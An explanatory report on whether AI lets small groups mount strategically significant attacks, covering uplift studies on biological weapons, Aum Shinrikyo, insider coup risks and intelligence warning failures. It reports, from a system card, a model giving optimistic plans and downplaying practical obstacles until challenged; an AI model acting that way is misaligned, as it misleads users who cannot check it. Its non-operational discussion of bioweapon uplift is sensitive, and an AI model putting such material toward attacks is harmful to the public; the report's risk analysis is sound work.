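# AI-enabled attacks by small groups: how few people, how little warning, how much advantage

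## What the threat is said to be

An AI-enabled small-group attack is one that a few people, or at most a few dozen, plan and carry out using AI systems for much of the work that would otherwise require a large staff. They may act for themselves, for a state, or from inside a company that builds AI. Security analysts worried about small groups with powerful weapons long before today's AI existed. The current, stronger claim is that a handful of people could prepare an attack with little visible trace, carry it out quickly, and achieve a military effect that once took an army or a national weapons programme.

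Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, do what only state programmes could do before. People usually doubt that non-state groups can mount sophisticated attacks, he writes, because these groups lack money, infrastructure and scientific skill. Access to a highly capable AI could substitute for skilled people and expensive research facilities. He expects that such groups would get a model that is good enough, even if it is not the best in the world, before anyone can put effective global safeguards in place.

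The argument depends partly on AI agents. An agent is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs, and works through the steps itself, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own and so might augment or even replace human actors. If agents can replace people, the number of people in a group is no longer a measure of what the group can do.

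The other is the open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the user's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it without the developer's supervision, so none of those checks applies. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a 2025 paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet judged that open models were not far behind those of the leading companies, and that the United States has no control over what developers abroad release.

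### Four premises

Taken whole, the claim is hard to test. It comes apart into four premises:

1. Few people suffice. AI supplies enough skill and labour for a group of up to a few dozen to do what once took a large organisation.
2. Their preparation goes unnoticed. It leaves few signatures (a signature is any observable trace, such as a purchase, a message, a movement or a recruit), or nobody puts the signatures together in time.
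3. The effect is decisive and quick. The attack does damage that matters in a war or a crisis before the victim can step in to limit it.
4. The advantage outlasts the victim's response. Once the victim has repaired, retaliated or adapted, the attacker is still better off.

Warning is information about a coming attack that arrives early enough, and that officials believe enough, to act on. A group's signatures may not meet that standard, so it can leave plenty of traces and still achieve surprise.

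Any one of the premises can be true while the others are false. Five people may be enough to build a terrible weapon, but police may still catch them because a supplier reported an odd order. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with thousands of staff after joining the treaty that bans such weapons, so secrecy does not require a small group. A nuclear first strike would be quick and devastating, but only a nuclear power could launch one. A country can also gain a lasting lead over a rival without attacking it, by adopting a new technology earlier and more effectively.

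The full claim requires all four premises to be true. For illustration, a reader who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the full claim about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But the premises aren't independent. Fewer people usually means fewer messages and fewer potential informers, so small numbers and secrecy tend to go together. An attack big enough to change a war, however, will generally take more material, rehearsal and time, and each of these leaves traces that make secrecy harder.

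A small group can be dangerous even if not all four premises hold. A group that only wants to kill people does not need a lasting advantage. So even a good argument that small groups cannot overturn the balance of power does not show that this danger is any smaller.

### Who the small group is

Much of the literature is about non-state groups, such as terrorist organisations and sects. The standard examples are Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Such groups are short of expertise, which AI might supply. Their aims range from extortion to revenge to destruction for its own sake, and threats of retaliation may not deter them.

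A covert state unit is small by choice, because small teams keep secrets better, as Ukraine's security service showed with Operation Spider's Web, its 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. The unit has a budget, an intelligence service and safe territory behind it, so its successes show little about what the same number of people could do alone. The state usually wants a better position against a rival, so it cares far more than a sect does about whether the advantage lasts. It also has much to lose if the victim finds out who did it. Generous and colleagues point out that only the prospect of getting caught deters an aggressor, and they worry that AI could make confident attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) impossible, either through weapons whose origin is hard to trace or through disinformation that hides the culprit.

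Another possible threat comes from insiders who control advanced AI, such as a few executives or engineers at a leading company, or officials with authority over a government's systems. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. He was concerned with the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, but whoever directed such a model would also command the labour of a very large organisation without recruiting anybody, and could use it to seek political power. Researchers at the organisation Forethought examined this possibility in 2025 as AI-enabled coups. Insiders face different difficulties from other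 groups, because the AI has to be that good and their colleagues have to miss what they are doing with it.

These categories can overlap. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state attackers. A covert unit that stole such a model would have some of the insiders' capabilities, at least while it had the computing power to run it.

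### From a hit to a lasting lead

It is easy to slide from "the attack worked" to "the attacker wins", and there are several steps in between.

A tactical success means that the attackers hit what they aimed at, as when a drone destroys a bomber on the ground. A strategic effect is damage that changes what a state can do in a war or crisis, beyond the loss of the target itself. For example, drones might destroy so many bombers that the air force has to give up a whole class of missions. Who gains in the long run also depends on how the victim responds, since it may disperse its remaining aircraft, switch to missiles, or hit back harder than before.

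A strategic advantage is an improvement in one side's position that lasts beyond its rival's first response. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was a real but temporary advantage of this kind. It began in 1945 and ended four years later, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviet effort, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

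A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The United States never had one, even during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons. Today it would presumably require taking away other states' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A state might qualify if it could find and destroy every hostile missile submarine and mobile launcher, and shoot down whatever its rivals still managed to fire. The EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. This distinction matters for small groups because the ability to threaten millions of deaths would not in itself let a group rule anyone.

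Much of what people fear from AI weapons falls short of undermining a nuclear deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. They expect that such weapons could confer sweeping advantages while leaving the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. They also acknowledge that some weapons might erode the deterrent, which would be a more serious threat.

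Some writers argue that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world, and that this could be a non-state actor as well as a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this argument along with the replies that countermeasures would reduce the lead or that espionage would make it short-lived. The nuclear precedent gives the espionage reply only modest support. On Bostrom's dates, spying shortened the American nuclear monopoly by a year or two, and the Soviet Union otherwise caught up through its own work.

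### Where the idea came from

The worry about small groups took roughly its present form in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which set out what its 26 authors expected over roughly the next five years. The paper built on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. It argues from general properties of AI. An AI system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do many more such tasks. Software also spreads quickly. Together, these properties should let more people carry out a given attack, let them do it more often, and make more targets worth attacking.

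Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Tailoring takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between sending a few good messages and many bad ones. Automating the research and writing removes much of that trade-off. They applied the same logic to physical attacks, with one person launching many armed drones.

Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to attribute. This is different from preparation going unnoticed, because a state can see an attack coming and still fail to establish who was behind it. In one of their invented scenarios, a bomb hidden in a commercial cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and investigators trace the robot to the shop that sold it but no further. In the terms above, the killing is a tactical success, but it doesn't shift the balance between states.

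Bostrom's paper, published the following year, describes a larger threat. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, most of them beneficial or mixed, and asks whether the urn holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventive policing and global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

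Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability bear on small groups. The first, "easy nukes", takes its name from a thought experiment in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. The danger comes from wide access, since among enough people somebody will want to use the weapon. It also depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they could make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, civilisation might well cope, although terrorism would become much worse. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

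The other type, "safe first strike", involves large states with ordinary motives rather than small groups. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so the superpower that struck first would be largely unharmed. The incentive to strike first endangers everyone. The claim about AI and small groups combines the easy access of the first type with the strategic advantage of the second, so an argument for either type alone doesn't establish it.

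The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that smaller and smaller groups can do more and more harm. He had yet to see a data series showing this trend for bombs, germs or computer hacking. His objection should lower confidence that the trend is already under way, but it offers less reassurance about AI, because a record of past attacks cannot show an ability that groups have only just acquired and not yet used.

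By 2025 the idea had reached American defence planning. Mitre's testimony drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. They named five problems it could pose for national security: "wonder weapons" that give a sudden first-mover advantage, a general shift in the balance of power, nonexperts who gain the ability to develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act independently and beyond human control, and instability as nations and companies race.

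Wonder weapons and empowered nonexperts both bear directly on small-group attacks. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which finds and exploits weaknesses so well that the victim can't strike back in cyberspace. This is a claim about how decisive the attack would be, not how few people could carry it out. For nonexperts, he describes AI as a "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps to a beginner. He adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it, though he thinks agents and other technology are lowering the practical barriers too.

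James Fearon, who takes up the same five problems in the Perry World House volume, considers wonder weapons and a sudden shift of power too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He argues that major cities would remain vulnerable to nuclear weapons even if one side had AGI, because there are many ways to deliver such weapons and a threatened state would work hard to preserve them. He worries considerably more about nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction, so on his view AI could make small groups much more dangerous without making any of them dominant.

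In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that AI was already reducing the talent, materials and time that serious threats require, but did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society or nation. They warned that this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time, rather than a fundamental limit on how few resources it takes to cause large-scale harm.

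## How few people an attack needs, and what AI changes

A weapons programme employs many people because no one person has everything the work requires. Some understand the science, some have the practical skills, and others do the routine work or find supplies. All of them have to keep the work secret. Whether a handful of people can now manage depends on which of these jobs AI can take over.

### What an attack requires

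An attack takes knowledge, tacit knowledge, labour, materials, and trust among the people involved. AI helps most with knowledge. Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a manual can't answer a follow-up question or help when something goes wrong. A chatbot can at least try to do both. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that someone who types a question now gets all the information pulled together, where before they would have searched for the pieces and probably failed.

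Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching somebody experienced and then failing under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid accurately. An AI model can explain how to do this and comment on a photograph of the result, but the student still has to do it. Robots may eventually take over some of this work. Kempkey and colleagues cite laboratory systems in which AI plans experiments and runs them on robotic equipment, though a group would first have to get hold of such a laboratory.

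AI can replace a lot of labour when the results are easy to check. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, who might come up with one promising but long-shot idea for breaking a code in a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. By their estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search is worthwhile even if each idea is very unlikely to work. A computer can test a code-breaking method, but somebody has to build a physical weapon and try it to find out whether it works. Attacks on software largely avoid this problem, so the case that a few people are enough is stronger for them.

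AI can advise on materials but can't supply them. This limit is clearest for nuclear weapons. Kempkey and colleagues quote a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them, lost control of its stocks, or collapsed. Makers of synthetic DNA and other suppliers can also refuse or report an order.

The need for trust limits a conspiracy because every extra member is a possible informer. In 2015 a French far-right extremist offered a Ukrainian serviceman money for rifles and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border the following year. He had planned 15 attacks. AI could have helped him plan them without another person knowing. Kempkey and colleagues think this is one of AI's main attractions for plotters,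 because it offers someone working alone something like a mentor's guidance. But he would still have needed a seller, and a plotter who uses a commercial chatbot risks being noticed by the company that runs it.

AI therefore makes planners and researchers easier to do without, but a group needs people to handle equipment or obtain supplies about as much as before.

### One hard step

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which have to work. If each has a 50% chance, the whole attack has about a 0.1% chance (0.5 to the tenth power). If each has a 90% chance, the figure rises to about 35%. If AI brings nine of the steps up to 90% but one physical step stays at 5%, the whole attack has about a 2% chance. Even if AI made the other nine steps certain, the attack would still have only a 5% chance.

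In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera considers an attack that requires seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is less than 1%. She concludes that an unskilled attacker without very substantial resources would find it nearly impossible to complete every step, even if AI helped with some of them.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on two assumptions that favour the defender. The first is that the group gets only one try at each step. With ten tries at the 5% step, it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, though each try takes time and materials and may attract attention. The second is that the steps are independent. But a team that is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next, so some teams will do much better than the average figures suggest.

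Small improvements can also add up if they reach every step. Raising all ten steps from 50% to 70% lifts the overall chance from 0.1% to almost 3%, a nearly thirtyfold increase. If one step stays at 5% while the other nine rise to 70%, the overall chance is only about 0.2%. The danger therefore depends far more on whether AI helps with whatever is holding a particular group back than on how much it helps on average.

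### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had many resources that small groups usually lack. By the mid-1990s the sect had thousands of followers in Japan and more in Russia, a lot of money, and trained scientists in its inner circle. It began working on biological weapons around 1990 and released what it made on several occasions over the next few years, but none of these releases is known to have killed anyone.

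The sect's chemical programme was more effective. Its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen in the Tokyo subway the following year, and injured thousands. Its leaders had planned far more casualties, but the large plant they built to mass-produce the gas never worked as intended, and they rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

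The sect's size helped it less than one might expect, because only a small inner circle could know about the weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, chose people for key jobs partly for their loyalty, and members had good reason to fear telling him that a project had failed. The group started new projects before it had mastered the old ones. It also couldn't ask outside specialists for help without revealing what it was doing. Money and recruits solved none of these problems, and the recruits made secrecy harder.

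There is a decent case that better advice would have been enough. The sect's biologists spent years on material that could not do what they wanted, and they apparently didn't understand why. A competent adviser might have explained the problem early on. An AI adviser would also have been private, and Asahara could not have punished it for bringing bad news. The chemical programme supports this case, because it had a capable chemist and produced a weapon that killed people.

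The counterargument is that even with this chemist, the sect failed to produce its weapon on the scale it wanted, and its delivery methods were crude. Good advice would not have made Asahara patient or given his biologists practical skill. They would also have needed to recognise good advice, which is difficult for people who don't already understand the subject. Better advice would probably have prevented some of the sect's failures, but it faced several obstacles at once, and only some came from a lack of knowledge.

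The record shouldn't be too reassuring, though. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, because most of the chambers are empty but a group that keeps trying may eventually reach a loaded one.

### What the uplift studies found

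Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. A 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest was an early attempt to measure it for biological attacks. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged the plans, and those from the teams with AI were not significantly better. The study tested only planning, and the models it used are now several generations old.

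AI has since become very good at written tests of biology. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To test whether novices could use this ability, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models.

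On one widely used test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A written test doesn't show whether somebody can do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial so far of AI help in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.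 Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants could try each one as often as they liked.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result, as Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The researchers had chosen the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

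The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its largest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Its members also got further through the intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped modestly, but they may have made no difference or even lowered the success rate somewhat. For those participants and models, AI seems unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as likely.

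The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the tasks into a single project. The trial was easier than a real attempt in these respects, and about 94% of the beginners still failed. However, real attackers could have more than eight weeks and might be better at using AI.

Wrong advice may partly explain why AI didn't help more. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. The need for tacit knowledge may also have limited AI's help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single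 AI model, presumably because it can show people what to do.

How long this result is likely to hold depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked hands-on practice, better models will help only slowly. If the models' answers misled them, newer models may already do better, but there doesn't seem to be a published trial of the same kind with 2026 models.

In December 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that current models could successfully guide users through the technical work of developing a biological weapon, including one of its hardest stages. This was a much more worrying conclusion than that of RAND's study the year before. Kempkey and colleagues note that the two RAND papers used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the later paper doesn't simply overturn the earlier one. It is also compatible with Hong's trial, because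 Brent and McKelvey's evidence is that models can give adequate instructions, while the trial is evidence that novices often fail to get such instructions or carry them out. If Brent and McKelvey's assessment is right, lack of knowledge is ceasing to be the main obstacle for people who can already do the work.

The companies that build the models have become more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, sets out two thresholds. The lower threshold is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it, but admits that it is hard to be sure. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it. OpenAI similarly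 rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialised biology model, "High" for biological and chemical risk but below "Critical".

These ratings are partly precautionary. As evidence for them, Anthropic asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist.

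Another exercise tested whether AI could stand in for specialists. Five small teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease, with help from the model and from people skilled in using it. Only two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from those teams, and seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise covered only planning, and the non-specialists had doctorates, but it is direct evidence that a small team can now work in fields its members don't know.

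The same *System Card* reports that the model tended to offer optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until a user challenged it, and that some of its figures were guesses. This matters for amateurs, because users who knew enough to question the model caught more of these mistakes, while the others carried them forward. The model would have served Aum Shinrikyo's biologists poorly, because people in their group were already afraid to say that a plan was failing.

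For now, AI probably does more for a few capable people than for a few beginners. Anthropic came close to saying so in June 2026, when it judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The small groups that benefit most would probably be covert state units or unusually skilled sects. Even a skilled team would have to get materials and do physical work. Nobody has run a laboratory trial to measure how much AI speeds up experts trying to build a weapon.

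### AI in known attack plots

People planning attacks already use AI. As evidence, Kempkey and colleagues cite a Militant Wire article by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber that collects cases from 2025, including the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, a truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. The New Orleans attacker killed 14 people, mainly by driving into a crowd. Only the attackers died in the other two cases.

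AI seems to have added little to any of this. In a September 2025 review for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, David Wells described terrorists' use of AI as mostly ad hoc and experimental. He found no publicly known case in which generative AI provided something that would have been hard to get another way. Europol's figures for 2024, the year before these attacks, show the usual conventional methods: 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. Extremists used generative AI for propaganda and hate speech instead.

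As of August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues still saw only limited evidence that AI had made attacks more successful than traditional methods would have. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary terrorism, because most attackers choose simple methods that work, such as vehicle attacks, and these don't require AI. It is weaker evidence about rare, ambitious plots. There have been very few of those with or without AI, so a handful of cases from 2025 could easily fail to show a change in how likely the next one is to succeed.

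### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues offer a simple way of putting these considerations together:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state groups try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm done when it does. Suppose groups made ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people. The expected toll would be 200 deaths a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate but left severity unchanged, the expected toll would rise to 800.

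The number of groups that attempt an attack deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the ten-step example, a group with one bottleneck had about a 2% chance of success. If a hundred such groups tried, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a similar worry, that a large number of malicious but otherwise average people could rent a powerful AI. David Manheim, a researcher whom Transformer interviewed, says attacks have been rare mainly because most people don't want to commit them, and those who do rarely have the skills and resources. AI could give skills to people who already want to attack, but it wouldn't by itself make more people want to. Kempkey and colleagues add that many armed groups avoid indiscriminate killing because they depend on local people for recruits and support.

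The paper examines whether more wars outside the great powers, such as civil wars and insurgencies, would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves. It considers three routes: fighters could bring home skills from war zones, AI could help plan attacks, or AI could help separate groups cooperate. For each route, it rates how likely each factor is to rise. The table shows the near-term rating first, then the rating for a future with more advanced AI.

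| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely → unlikely | Likely or probable → highly likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility → likely or probable | Realistic possibility → likely or probable | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Low |

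The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely or probable" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. Each rating is the chance that a factor will increase at all, so a factor rated "highly likely" to increase could increase only slightly. The ratings also assume that armed groups get hold of sufficiently capable AI.

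The route with the highest rating, learning in war zones, depends least on AI. People gain tacit knowledge there, which the laboratory trial suggests a chatbot has trouble passing on. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Thomas Hegghammer on Western jihadists who went to fight abroad. At most one in nine came back and joined a plot at home, but the plots with such veterans were more likely to kill people. Mexican drug cartels quickly learned to use drones, going from 5 attacks in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion later to train with drones, so that can't explain the earlier growth. So far, Kempkey and colleagues have seen human skill spread by these routes, but not AI capability.

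Of the ratings Kempkey and colleagues give AI-assisted planning, severity is the lowest, because help with planning doesn't remove the difficulty of getting materials, building a weapon and using it unnoticed. They think AI agents could begin to close this gap between planning an attack and carrying it out. They also say the risk from biological attacks in particular could be much higher than their ratings imply if RAND's December 2025 findings hold up.

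The model helps show where AI might matter, but it isn't really a forecast. It has no numbers for the size of any change, and multiplying averages hides the cases that matter most here, where one unusually capable group gains on all three factors at once.

### A grave danger but a poor weapon of war

An attack's severity is how much harm it does, which is different from how much it helps the attacker in a war. Biological weapons are the clearest example. A pathogen could kill more people than almost anything else a small group might use, but a commander would struggle to use it for a particular purpose. Disease takes time to spread, so the attacker can't count on it to weaken the enemy on a chosen day. It also strikes people the attacker had no reason to target, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side.

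It can be hard to know whether such an attack has worked. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst proposed spreading smallpox among Native Americans with infected blankets. About a hundred Native Americans died in Ohio Country that year, according to Transformer, but it is still unclear how many died because of the plan and how many from other outbreaks.

Disease can weaken armed forces. In 2020 an outbreak of COVID-19 kept the US aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* at Guam for about two months. If an attacker could do that to several ships at the start of a crisis, the effect would be strategic. But the attacker would have to control when and where the outbreaks occurred and avoid disabling its own forces. The victim would still have working nuclear missiles and a strong reason to find out who was responsible. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in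 1969, one reason he gave was that such weapons have unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable consequences.

Not every government has drawn the same conclusion. According to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states probably still have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These states may want the weapons for assassination, sabotage or a last-ditch deterrent, none of which requires the weapon to win a war. A sect that only wants mass death has even less reason to care about timing or control.

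The conquest of Mexico is a counterexample, because smallpox helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs. Transformer gives an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths from the disease in 1519 and 1520. Many of the invaders had already survived smallpox and were immune, while the Aztecs were not. A modern attacker that wanted the same advantage would have to vaccinate its own population first, which takes far more than a few dozen people and is very hard to hide.

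## Why preparation by a small group is hard to detect

A government preparing a biological attack could hardly vaccinate its whole population without rivals noticing, because millions of people would take part. Five people working in a rented building might leave few signs for others to notice. But whether they stay hidden also depends on the defenders, who often have more information before an attack than they manage to use.

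### How warning works

Warning has several steps, and an attack can come as a surprise if any one of them fails. Somebody has to collect the traces that preparation leaves. An analyst has to pick them out from all the other information that looks similar or points elsewhere, and see that they belong together. Then the people in charge have to believe the analyst and act in time.

The United States had collected a good deal of intelligence before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Its codebreakers could read Japanese diplomatic messages, including one that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report where warships lay in the harbour. Japan was asking about ships in other ports too, so this message was a less obvious clue then than it seems now. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter found in *Pearl Harbor* that several government agencies each held some of the evidence and nobody had put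 it together. Other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and secrecy rules kept some information from people who could have used it. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew saw the aircraft coming, but the officer who took their report assumed they were American bombers due from California.

In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling observes that people wait to act until they are sure the crisis has come, and by then it is usually too late. Analysts face a version of this problem every day. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a mathematical model to Pearl Harbor, describes the problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more signals. An early alarm is more likely to be wrong, and each wrong alarm makes the next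 one less convincing. Waiting is safer for the analyst's reputation, but it is more dangerous when the attackers need only a few weeks.

Richard Betts's *Surprise Attack* examines Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and concludes that the attackers achieved surprise mainly because political leaders disbelieved the warnings, rather than because intelligence services failed to give any. All these attackers were states with armies to move. Somebody usually notices an army's preparations, so the most likely failure is that leaders don't believe the warning. Five people may prepare an attack without leaving any signs that would lead to a warning.

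Military preparations have become harder to hide since then. *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, cites satellites, drones and the photographs of troop movements that civilians post online. These are much less useful for detecting preparations by a small group, which has no troops to move.

Nikki Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning falls on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, for example, Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning, but the message named targets in Southeast Asia and not Hawaii. Warnings about small groups often have the same weakness, because officials may have good reason to expect an attack without knowing who will carry it out or where.

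### 11 September and 7 October

Al-Qaeda used 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001, supported by a few organisers and helpers. American officials knew that summer that the group wanted to attack, and a briefing for President Bush on 6 August said Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. They also had some specific clues. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had written about extremists training at flight schools. In August a flight school in Minnesota reported a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, and the authorities arrested him. The CIA had known for more than a year that an Al-Qaeda member who became a hijacker had a US visa, but it didn't get him onto a watch list until late August.

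*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes legal and cultural barriers that stopped foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew before the September 11 attacks. Better sharing might have led investigators to some of the hijackers. But even combined, the clues did not include the date or the targets. The United States had no informant inside the plot, and most of the hijackers learned the details only late. The main failure was therefore in collecting intelligence, and the failure to combine the clues made it worse.

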